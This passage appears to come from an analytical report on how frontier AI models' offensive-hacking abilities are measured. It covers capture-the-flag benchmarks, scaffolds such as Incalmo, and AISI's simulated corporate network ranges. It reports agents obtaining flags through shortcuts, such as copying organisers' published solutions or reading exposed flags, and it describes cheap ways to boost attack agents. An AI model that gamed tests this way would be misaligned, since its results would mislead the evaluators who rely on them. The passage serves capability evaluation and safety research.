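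Koyalwar could not tell whether these models lacked the ability to carry out the attacks or would have shown it with another attempt, a different setup or a larger budget. Two ways of measuring this gave answers that differed by about a factor of five. The sample of 54 failures is also small, and the reading of them is somewhat subjective because one person did it. But sending the same request to the wrong machine 24 times is a failure to notice an error, and retrying doesn't help in such a case unless the error is diagnosed first.

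An attack can often succeed by more than one route. Half of the successful attempts departed from the route the challenge's author intended, and 27% of these used a different exploit. Some of the other departures were less impressive, because the models took the flag from exposed credentials or the testing equipment.

AgentCyberRange produced different results on how hard it is to find a flaw. Its web part has 110 flaws in 15 real applications, and Liu and colleagues concluded that agents failed there mainly because they did not explore enough. GPT-5.5 exploited 16.1% of the flaws unaided and 32.1% when told which web addresses were vulnerable. Also telling it the type of flaw added only one more percentage point. The effect on the other five systems ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of six.

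The two studies' results probably differ because their targets differ in size. On a small practice website, a model may quickly reach the vulnerable page and guess the flaw. In a large application, that page may appear only after someone has logged in and placed an order. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page but 11% of those six away. Both studies nevertheless found that recognising the type of flaw, the step most like a knowledge question, was rarely the main difficulty.

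### Which failures have eased since 2025

In late 2025, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* described models as strong at tactics and weak at strategy. They could often write the right command or suggest a sensible next test, but in long attacks they lost sight of the overall plan, forgot parts of the network or the results of earlier actions, and persisted with approaches that were not working. Longer attack chains were still an effective barrier to the models.

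By then, self-contained tasks were already becoming much easier for the models. Their success rate on Irregular's hardest private challenges had risen from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. Combining steps was increasingly the difficult part. Tests of single tasks don't show failures to combine steps, so they would overestimate what a model with this weakness can do. Irregular's description of CyScenarioBench, its test of multi-stage attacks, instead says that single-task tests conceal such failures "and therefore underestimate operational risk". Single-task tests would underestimate progress later, if models learned to combine steps after their scores on single tasks had stopped rising.

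That seems to have happened in 2026. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular measured a success rate of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Single-task scores had less room to rise. Astra averaged 100% both in the network attacks mentioned earlier and in finding and exploiting software flaws, where Sol had averaged 85%. Under the p^n model, a modest gain per step could produce the increase on CyScenarioBench. In a ten-step scenario, overall success rates of 27% and 59% correspond to 88% and 95% per step.

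But if Astra succeeds at every individual task, the model would predict 100% on the scenarios, not 59%. Either the steps in the scenarios are harder than the separate tasks, or combining them is itself difficult. The need to evade detection may also explain part of the shortfall, since the scenarios include monitoring tools that respond to the attacker.

Models have clearly improved at long-term planning and recovery, because CyScenarioBench tests both and no model could complete it by tactics alone. Memory has probably improved too, since an agent crossing a large network has to keep track of what it has learned. AISI's Zero Energy results suggest that long chains of steps no longer stop the best models, at least in that range. But Irregular has not published separate scores for planning, memory and recovery, so it is unclear which improved most.

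Stealth has not improved in the same way, since the two models nearly tied on Irregular's evasion challenges. This limits the value of retries in a defended network, where a failed attempt may give the attacker away. In the 32-step example, one retry per step would raise the chance of success from 3% to 72% if no failed attempt were detected, but to only 16% if half of them alerted a defender who then ended the attack.

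## How test conditions hide or inflate capability

A model's score on a practical test depends partly on its scaffold, its budget and the number of attempts allowed. If testers choose these conditions badly, the model scores below its real ability, and a knowledge benchmark then seems to overestimate it because the practical test has underestimated it. Practical scores can also be too high, for example when a model remembers a published solution.

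### Counting attempts

Testers usually report attempts as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They often run more than k attempts and use all of them for the estimate. If c of n runs succeeded, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain only failures. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 12 runs has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of 1 − 126/495, or about 75%. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

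Published evaluations have allowed very different numbers of attempts per task (k). *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists 3 for the original Cybench paper, 12 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If one success is enough, an agent with a 10% chance of success in each independent attempt would score 27%, 72% and 96% respectively.

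Extra attempts help less when an agent tends to fail the same tasks again, as in METR's data and AgentCyberRange. SRE-Bench asks agents to work out how 262 programs function without their source code. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of these tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved 96% within four. Most of the tasks Sol failed on its first attempt evidently required something it lacked.

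### Incalmo: a layer between plans and commands

Changing the scaffold can make a much larger difference. Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, using ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, modelled one network on that of Equifax, a credit agency that had a very costly data breach in 2017. In most of the networks, the goal was to extract every important data file. All the weaknesses were publicly known, and no one was defending the networks.

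Three models first attacked the networks by writing commands on a computer with the necessary tools installed. Each had five attempts at each network. Of the 150 attempts, 149 failed entirely and one partly succeeded, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 taking one of 25 files. PentestGPT, an earlier system in which a person carries out the model's suggestions, had no success in 30 further attempts.

The researchers then put a program called Incalmo between the model and the network. The model no longer had to write commands and instead chose from a few high-level tasks, such as scanning a network, moving to another machine or taking data out, which conventional software then performed. The model could also consult two Incalmo services. One recorded what the attack had discovered, and the other searched that record for possible routes to a target.

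With Incalmo, models made at least some progress towards the goal in nine of the ten networks and reached it completely in five. The count of nine is generous, since a network was included if a model took a single file in a single attempt. But by the same standard, models made progress in only one network without Incalmo. Anthropic reports that all six models tested with Incalmo achieved at least partial success in the Equifax simulation.

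The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, neither of which is a reasoning model. Singer and colleagues wanted to test o1, a reasoning model, but safeguards in its public interface stopped it from carrying out attacks. The original experiment therefore can't show whether reasoning models had more hidden ability than others. The researchers did find that a model without reasoning training could direct a multi-stage attack if it had enough help with the details.

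### How much of the planning was the model's own

The result seems to show that the models could already plan an attack and lacked only the skill to write the commands. Anthropic later interpreted Sonnet 3.5's success with the toolkit in roughly this way. A later version of the paper by Singer and colleagues, with 40 networks and newer models, makes it possible to check, because the researchers removed parts of Incalmo one at a time. They did this on ten of the networks with ten models, from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro:

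| What the model could use | Networks with at least partial success (of 10) |
| --- | --- |
| An ordinary command line | 2 at most |
| 19 ready-made small actions and both services | 0 |
| High-level tasks without the services | 1 to 5 fewer than with them |
| High-level tasks and both services | 6 to 9, depending on the model |

No model succeeded in any network with the 19 ready-made actions, even though each was already programmed correctly, so writing commands was probably not the only obstacle. The small set of actions may have been too restrictive, since Sonnet 4 did better with a command line. Still, the high-level tasks must have supplied more than correct commands. For example, when a model selected the task of moving to another machine, Incalmo searched for a suitable weakness and a way to exploit it, which is part of planning an attack.

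The logs of the unaided attempts also show poor planning. In the networks the researchers examined most closely, 47 to 90% of what the models tried could not have advanced the attack even if done perfectly. Incorrect commands caused 6 to 41% of the relevant tasks to fail.

So the models had a limited ability to plan. With Incalmo, they could often choose the next step from a short list of sensible ones, but they did much worse when they could type anything. This resembles the CTFKnow results, in which GPT-4o's score fell from 88% to 51% when researchers removed the answer options.

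Using fewer, larger steps also leaves fewer chances for failures to accumulate. Singer and colleagues found some evidence of this when they replaced Incalmo's conventional software with Sonnet 3.5 in three networks. The attack still succeeded in all three when Sonnet 3.5 took over some of the high-level tasks individually, including moving between machines, but it failed in all three when Sonnet 3.5 took over every task at once. Each AI component had only ten exchanges per task, so a higher limit might have changed this result.

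Some planning failures remained even with Incalmo's full help. Sonnet 4 succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks, compared with 3 using a command line, but it captured everything of value in only 9. It sometimes stopped after the first success, although it could have used Incalmo to find further routes. The three networks where it failed required one scan from outside and another from inside, and it didn't seem to account for the possibility that the second scan could reveal different machines. A person who understands networks would probably not make that mistake, and a good knowledge question could test for it.

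The gains are also weak evidence of how well the toolkit would work elsewhere. According to Anthropic, the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and an attacker would need different ones for a real network. But the results show that a score of zero can be a poor measure of a model's abilities, particularly when an early failure prevents the model from attempting later stages.

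### The Equifax network without the toolkit

*AI Models on Realistic Cyber Ranges*, Anthropic's January 2026 follow-up, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed the Equifax simulation with only a command line and standard security tools. Sonnet 3.5 had searched the computer it was working from, decided that the environment was too restricted, and given up without looking for the target network.

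Sonnet 4.5 scanned the target, recognised a weakness from 2017, and wrote a working exploit without looking anything up. It then found credentials on the first machine and used them to reach the databases. This took both knowledge and the skill to use it. A model that didn't recognise the weakness would have had a much harder time, and a knowledge benchmark might well have asked about it, since the real Equifax breach made it famous. This is some evidence that knowledge still limits what models can do.

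Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 85%. On five of the nine networks in the follow-up, it still made no meaningful progress without the Incalmo toolkit. But for the Equifax simulation, the earlier result with Incalmo had correctly indicated what a later model would do without it. Testing with unusually strong tools may give some warning of what models will soon be able to do with ordinary ones, although one network is not enough to tell how reliable that warning is.

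### Five ways to improve an agent

An attacker doesn't have to use an agent in the form in which someone tested it. Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker could improve one cheaply, without a stronger model or outside information. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model that does not reason at length, and 36 tasks from InterCode-CTF. Its success rate in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds was 58%. They then tried five changes:

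- Repeating the task. Further attempts raised the success rate, but each added less than the one before.
- Allowing more rounds per attempt. Going from 10 to 30 rounds helped, although the agent sometimes got stuck and kept issuing the same command.
- Rewriting the instructions after a failure. The model read the record of its failed attempt and wrote new instructions for the next one. This worked better than simply repeating the task and gave the largest gain.
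- Training the model on its own successes. Just 33 successful attempts at practice tasks were enough to improve its results on other tasks. But longer training made its attempts more alike, so repeating a task helped less.
- Redesigning the workflow. The model proposed changes to its own scaffold, and the researchers kept those that did best on practice tasks. The results improved overall but varied a lot from one design to the next.

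The best method raised the success rate from 58% to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%, or about eight more of the 36 tasks. It took eight hours of computing on a single advanced chip and cost less than $36. Part of the increase arises because Wei and colleagues compared a single attempt at baseline with the best of several attempts afterwards. This comparison is fair for an attacker who can keep trying, but it doesn't mean that each attempt became 40% more likely to succeed.

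The diminishing returns from repetition roughly follow a formula that Wei and colleagues take from earlier research. With positive constants a and b, it can be written as

pass@k ≈ e^(−a / k^b)

A baseline of 58% corresponds to a = 0.545. If b were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, four attempts would give 76% and sixteen would give 87%. The first quadrupling would thus add 18 points and the second 11.

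An attacker studying a copy of a program on their own computer can retry as often as they like, but an attacker in a live network can't undo a failed attempt. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the two situations separately. Multi-stage attacks mostly take place in live networks, where repetition and rewritten instructions, the improvements that needed the least compute in the study, are much less useful. Larger token budgets can still help within one attempt, and AISI found that models kept making progress on its ranges as their budgets grew.

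Of the five improvements, only self-training changes the model, so a knowledge benchmark would miss the gains from the other four, whether or not the model had reasoning training.

Practical tests that use a single fixed scaffold and budget often miss the gain too. They may also contain tasks that no agent can solve, which limit the top score just as errors in an answer key do. Wei and colleagues removed ten of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks because they were unsolvable, and *CyberEvolver* (2026) left out eight of the 200 tasks in NYU CTF Bench, a collection of university competition problems, because they would not start.

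### Flags recovered without an attack

Tests can also inflate capability when agents recover flags through shortcuts. The August 2026 study *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* used agents' logs to measure how often this happens. Two AI judges from different companies labelled each step, marking where an attack took place and where the flag first appeared. Security researchers checked a tenth of the labels without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that the agent had not demonstrated one.

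The six models recovered 1,056 flags. They obtained 72.9% of them by carrying out an attack and another 10.9% by reasoning that human reviewers confirmed, with no visible attack. Reasoning alone seems a legitimate way to solve a cryptography puzzle, for example, so the remaining 16.2% is probably a better estimate of the share of undeserved flags than the 27.1% obtained without an executed attack.

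Agents got most of the undeserved flags because the flag was exposed somewhere they could read it. This happened in 151 cases, compared with 17 in which the agent recalled or looked up a solution. Better task design would prevent many of the exposures, but keeping tasks out of training data would not. In one of the 17 cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to analyse, remarked that the challenge was "well-known", and gave the correct flag anyway. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target website, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag from it.

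Counting only flags from executed attacks lowered every model's score by 17 to 23%. It also changed the models' ranking considerably, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings. A practical benchmark, like a knowledge benchmark, can therefore mislead readers about which of two similar models is better.

### Memorised solutions and recent flaws

Testers can look for memorisation by comparing agents' scores on old and new tasks. According to the same study of agents' logs, *CTFusion* (2026) found that agents solved 14.4% of tasks from the published NYU CTF Bench but only 6.3% in live competitions. The live tasks may have been harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference. Giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, but some of that gain came from finding public solutions, which supplied several of the flags it submitted.

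ExploitBench tests whether agents can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

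OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. The two scores measure different things, so the 61-point drop can't be read as a measure of memorisation. The original benchmark combines the results of five attempts and gives credit for partial progress. The newer version tests whether the agent achieves full control, and its score is evidently an average over several attempts, since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8. An agent with a 39% chance of success on each flaw would, in five independent attempts, succeed at least once on 92% of them. OpenAI also notes that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's rules.

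GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original test and 5.5% on the newer version. Memorisation probably explains part of the drop, but these two scores aren't enough to tell how much. It can't explain Astra's success on the recent flaws, because Astra also found and used two that no one had reported before. Sol's 5.5% was also too low, because the test ended each attempt after 300 turns. With fewer limits, Sol reached 11.5%, so one test condition had hidden about half of its measured ability.

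Astra's score was 1.3 times Sol's on the original benchmark and 3.4 times Sol's less restricted score on the newer version, which uses recent flaws. The original made both models look stronger than they would be against new flaws, and its ceiling hid much of the difference between them.

Whether remembered solutions should count depends on what the test is for. They are weak evidence of a model's ability to attack a fully updated system. But many organisations are slow to install updates, and a remembered flaw works against them as well as a newly discovered one. Sonnet 4.5's success in the Equifax simulation depended on remembering a known flaw.

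### How Cybench went out of date

Cybench was a hard practical test at first. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model o1-preview, on 40 professional-level tasks. Without guidance, the agents solved only tasks that had taken the first human team 11 minutes or less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 46%, in the 2025 results from Sanz-Gómez and colleagues. In 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the harder version, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at the first attempt.

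These results come from different scaffolds and budgets, so they don't form a precise trend. But for the best models, Cybench now has the same ceiling problem as CyberMetric.

Cybench can still look difficult under other conditions. In the study of agents' logs, which included GPT-5.5, the typical model recovered a flag in 36% of its Cybench attempts. The researchers had limited each attempt to $3, and at least one target was unreachable. Of the recovered flags, 31% had neither an executed attack nor a confirmed derivation behind them. The results therefore underestimated what the models could do with more resources and overcounted the attacks they had carried out.

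OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag tasks and another practical benchmark because recent models do too well on them. One replacement, Sandbox Bench, has 22 targets, and all but one of the flaws in them were previously unknown. Astra broke 10 targets and Sol broke one. Models can't have memorised published exploits for the unknown flaws, but OpenAI is reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers. Once the details are public, later models may learn them in training, and the test will need new flaws.

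## Results on simulated company networks

Cyber ranges are the published tests closest to a real multi-stage attack, because an agent has to get through a whole network on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest series of range results. The series begins with GPT-4o, released in August 2024, which made almost no progress, and runs to December 2026.

### How AISI builds and scores a range

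AISI's experts build a range from virtual machines, services and deliberate weaknesses, arranged so that completing each stage makes the next one possible. The attacker starts with access to the network. The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated corporate network, has about 20 machines in four separate parts, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database, which requires exploring the network, obtaining passwords, moving between machines and working out how a program functions.

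*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the agent as standard, with ordinary security tools. When the record of earlier work gets too long, the agent's scaffold condenses it. The 32 steps fall into nine milestones.

A range has two main scores: the average number of steps completed and the share of runs that complete the whole attack. A run that stops at step 31 adds nearly the maximum to the first score and nothing to the second. Neither score reflects stealth, because an agent on The Last Ones is not penalized for setting off alarms.

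In its early 2026 study, AISI estimated that the range would take a human expert 14 hours, but since April it has given the figure as 20 hours on its pages. The change affects predictions based on time horizons. Under Ord's half-life formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 10.5 hours has a 40% chance of completing a 14-hour attack and a 27% chance of completing a 20-hour one.

### The Last Ones

With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. No model had yet completed every step. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first full completion. With 100 million tokens per run, Mythos Preview completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

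Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps across ten runs, 96 of them in the three runs it finished. Its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 usually completed. Much of the improvement in the average therefore came from the three runs that got past whatever stopped the others.

The averages also show how reliable a model must be at each step. If it succeeds at every step with the same probability p and stops at its first unrecoverable failure, the expected number of completed steps is

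p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

Solving this for p gives the third column of the table below. The fourth column is p³², the completion rate that would follow.

| | Average steps | Implied success per step | Implied completion rate | Actual completions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 10 million tokens | 1.7 | 63% | 0% | None |
| Opus 4.6, 10 million tokens | 9.8 | 91% | 5% | None |
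| Opus 4.6, 100 million tokens | 16 | 95% | 22% | None |
| Mythos Preview, 100 million tokens | 22 | 98% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Here p includes any retries, so it measures whether the model eventually gets past a step.

Both models completed fewer runs at the larger budget than the formula implies. Neither shortfall is conclusive, since Opus 4.6 would fail all ten runs about 9% of the time even if its true completion rate were 22%. But a few unusually hard steps would produce this pattern, and other models have stalled at particular points in the range.

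GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts according to gentic.news, but in 3 of 10 according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, which covers a May update from AISI. According to the same update, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10. Ten runs per model are too few to rank the models, since the difference between 3 and 6 successes is only about 1.4 standard errors.

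The Decoder reported that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing The Last Ones on average. The range had therefore gone from unsolved to nearly saturated in about five months. AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart.

### What a larger token budget buys

A run on The Last Ones can use far more computing than a typical capture-the-flag attempt, and the extra budget helps. AISI found that performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens, with no sign of levelling off:

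steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. Over that range, Opus 4.6's average rose from 9.8 steps to 16, an average of nearly two more steps for each doubling of the budget.

Increasing the token budget is probably the easiest form of elicitation, because whoever runs the agent only has to pay for more tokens. A run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. Testing that model with only 10 million tokens would have missed more than a third of the progress it could make.

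Still, if the logarithmic trend holds, finishing an attack by increasing the token budget becomes expensive. At the rate above, Opus 4.6 would need about 380 times as many tokens to raise its average from 16 steps to 32, at a cost of around $32,000 per run. This extrapolates far beyond what AISI tested, and a model might get stuck at some step whatever its budget. After two months of model development, Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6 on the same budget, about the same gain as from a tenfold increase in tokens.

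A token budget like this helps little on knowledge benchmarks, since a model can't test an answer and try again. However, the token results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the total also includes commands, their output and everything the model rereads. AISI has not published runs of The Last Ones that compare the same model with and without deliberation.

### The industrial-control range

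AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. It has only seven steps, but models did worse on it. In the early 2026 study, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got beyond the third. Older models had not reliably completed any steps.

Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April. AISI pointed out that this revealed little about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office systems that come first.

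The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts in May, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In February, the best models had typically completed only one of the range's seven steps.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. It worked with the American security company SpecterOps on the hardest, Zero Energy, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network.

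AISI did not plant a way into Zero Energy, which is the crucial difference from The Last Ones. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can discover an attack path in a network that specialists designed to be secure. Even the designers didn't know whether one existed. When a route has been planted, an agent can be sure that a solution exists, and the weaknesses are usually of a recognisable type.

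The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) lists the network's main defences in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The company keeps its office, management and research accounts in three separate systems, so control of one does not automatically give control of the others. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work. The network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and software on the machines looks for malicious activity. The agent started with a connection to the network but no account on it. Its only guidance was its objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part.

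AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled:

| | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

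The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for its true success rate. The contrast with Sol is far too large to be chance, and it is striking because Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones.

Both Astra models scored 100% on Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, so completion rates can't separate them, but the newer model was almost three times as fast and cost about 60% less. Sol scored zero. Without a count of partial progress, it is hard to tell how large an improvement the difference between 0 and 100% reflects, because a model that lacked one necessary skill and a model that lacked ten would both score zero.

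The token budget also affected these results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. At the same price per token, the $50 run would have used about 22 million. Under the 10-million-token limit used in the first comparison on The Last Ones, the model would probably have failed all 12 runs.

#### Experiments and new tools

When a protected service blocked the models, they formed a hypothesis about how it worked, designed an experiment to test it, and combined the result with what they had learned on other machines, rather than only working through a list of known techniques. They also built missing tools and repaired broken ones. This work drew on detailed knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges.

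Knowledge evidently still matters in such an attack, since a model that didn't understand cryptography could hardly have designed a useful experiment about it. But the models also had to discover something about this particular network that its designers had overlooked.

AISI's published summary doesn't establish how much of this came from reasoning training. The two generations of models probably differ in knowledge, programming skill and much else, and AISI didn't run any of them with deliberation switched off.

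#### How far the result carries over to real networks

Disabling the safeguards was the right choice for measuring ability, but it means that the results do not show what members of the public can do with these models. Several other conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company:

- Nobody was defending the network. The protective software ran automatically, but no security team or AI system investigated its alerts or responded to them.
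- AISI turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards stored login credentials, because they worked badly on the range's virtual machines.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so they were at least two months out of date.
- A configuration mistake in the range's router gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines that face outwards.

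The router mistake is probably the most serious of these for a claim about complete attacks, because it let the models skip an entire stage. They might have managed that stage too, but the test didn't measure it. The mistake matters less for comparing the models, because Sol presumably had the same advantage if it faced the same router, and it still failed.

The effect of having no defenders is harder to judge. A competent security team might well notice an agent that spends hours experimenting on protected services, and a single detection could end the attack. But the median run took 15.4 hours, while the median intruder in 2024 went unnoticed for 11 days. The comparison is rough because human intruders may be quieter than these agents, but many organisations would have to respond much faster than they do now to stop such an attack.

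Some differences from real networks may have made Zero Energy harder. It was small, with no real employees to deceive and none of the old, half-forgotten systems where attackers often find weaknesses. It also ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services, so it's unclear how the results would transfer. According to Zorz, AISI noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the models' results.

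AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy closely fits most of this description. The weakest match is "hardened", because of the missing protections and the router mistake.

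### How far open-weight models lag

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so defenders have until such models match the best closed ones to prepare. In July 2026, AISI estimated this delay at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. The gap between the two tests was larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

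Short tasks made both open models look closer to the frontier than the long attack did. This is the same kind of error that came from knowledge benchmarks in 2025, except that it now comes from short tasks. AgentCyberRange also found DeepSeek-V4-Pro far behind GPT-5.5. AISI treats its range comparison as weaker evidence because it has many more short tasks than ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, which probably lowered their scores slightly.

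The open models were cheaper. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on the range would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus 4.6, but the extra attempts would be little help if they all stalled at the same step.

A large difference in scores can correspond to a short delay when the leading models are improving quickly. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that a joint British and American test in July gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2% for hacking ability, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Moonshot AI, its developer, brought out the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and released the weights in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026)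 found that the new model was about equal to a closed model from June on three new ranges. That is a lag of four or five months, so the gap had broadly held while open models improved.

The evidence that Kimi matches Mythos 5 comes from a small number of runs. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed an attack on a small simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Given these results, either model could be somewhat better than the other. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so AISI didn't have to remove any safeguards.

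Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 solved Zero Energy. Martin also cites an NCSC assessment that open-weight models will probably reach the current closed frontier in 2027. If the lag of 4 to 7 months applied to the Astra models, an open model would solve Zero Energy in the first half of 2027. But that lag was measured on easier tests and may not hold for a jump as sudden as the one from Sol to Astra.

### CyScenarioBench

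Irregular's benchmark of multi-stage attacks is a second, independent measure of the same improvement. Irregular starts from real incidents, works out what the attackers had to decide and which steps depended on which, and builds new environments around those decisions. Some include simulated employees who react to the agent, or recordings it must extract information from. Irregular keeps the scenarios private, so a model can't have memorised published solutions.

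The rise from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra is less extreme than the jump on Zero Energy, probably because the ten scenarios vary in difficulty, which allows intermediate scores. Still, the improvement between these two generations of models is large on both tests.

Astra's success rate on whole attacks was more than double Sol's, but Irregular's single-task tests barely showed the improvement. These tests consist of 22 challenges in network attacks, software flaws and evading detection. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved all 22 at least once. Irregular later reported that Astra solved 20. Since Astra averaged 100% on network attacks and software flaws, the two it never solved must have been in evasion. Counting only solved challenges would therefore make Astra look slightly worse than Sol.

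The two reports also give an idea of how much these scores vary for reasons unrelated to ability:

| | Sol, first report | Sol, second report | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network attacks | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Software flaws | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 28% | 27% | 59% |

Sol's average scores on single tasks differ by four to six points between the two reports. Astra's six-point lead in network attacks is therefore hardly larger than the variation in one model's results. Its 32-point lead on the scenarios is much larger than that variation, although the first report covered 11 scenarios and the second 10.

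The scenarios are still simulations, and Irregular acknowledges that its tools for measuring how errors accumulate are coarse. Its FrontierCyber benchmark is less artificial in one respect, because it uses current, real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Unlike the scenarios, most of these challenges test whether a model can break one system rather than cross a network. Besides planning long attacks better, Astra had therefore become better at finding and exploiting flaws it hadn't been told about, an improvement the saturated single-task tests couldn't measure.

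Neither model solved a FrontierCyber challenge in the hardest category, and Irregular found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". These results need not conflict with Astra's success on Zero Energy, because "hardened" describes individual products in FrontierCyber and a whole network in Zero Energy. A single product with all its defences in place may have no flaw that the model can find, but a network contains many products and connections, and the attacker needs only one workable route. Zero Energy also had some of its protections turned off.

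### How much of this a knowledge score could have shown

GPT-4o's score of 88.9% on CyberMetric left almost no room to register the progress that followed on the ranges. The Rasch model gives a rough idea of how little room there was. At a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the rise from 1.7 steps to 9.8 corresponds to a change in success per step from 63% to 91%. In log-odds, that is

ln(0.912/0.088) − ln(0.63/0.37) ≈ 1.8

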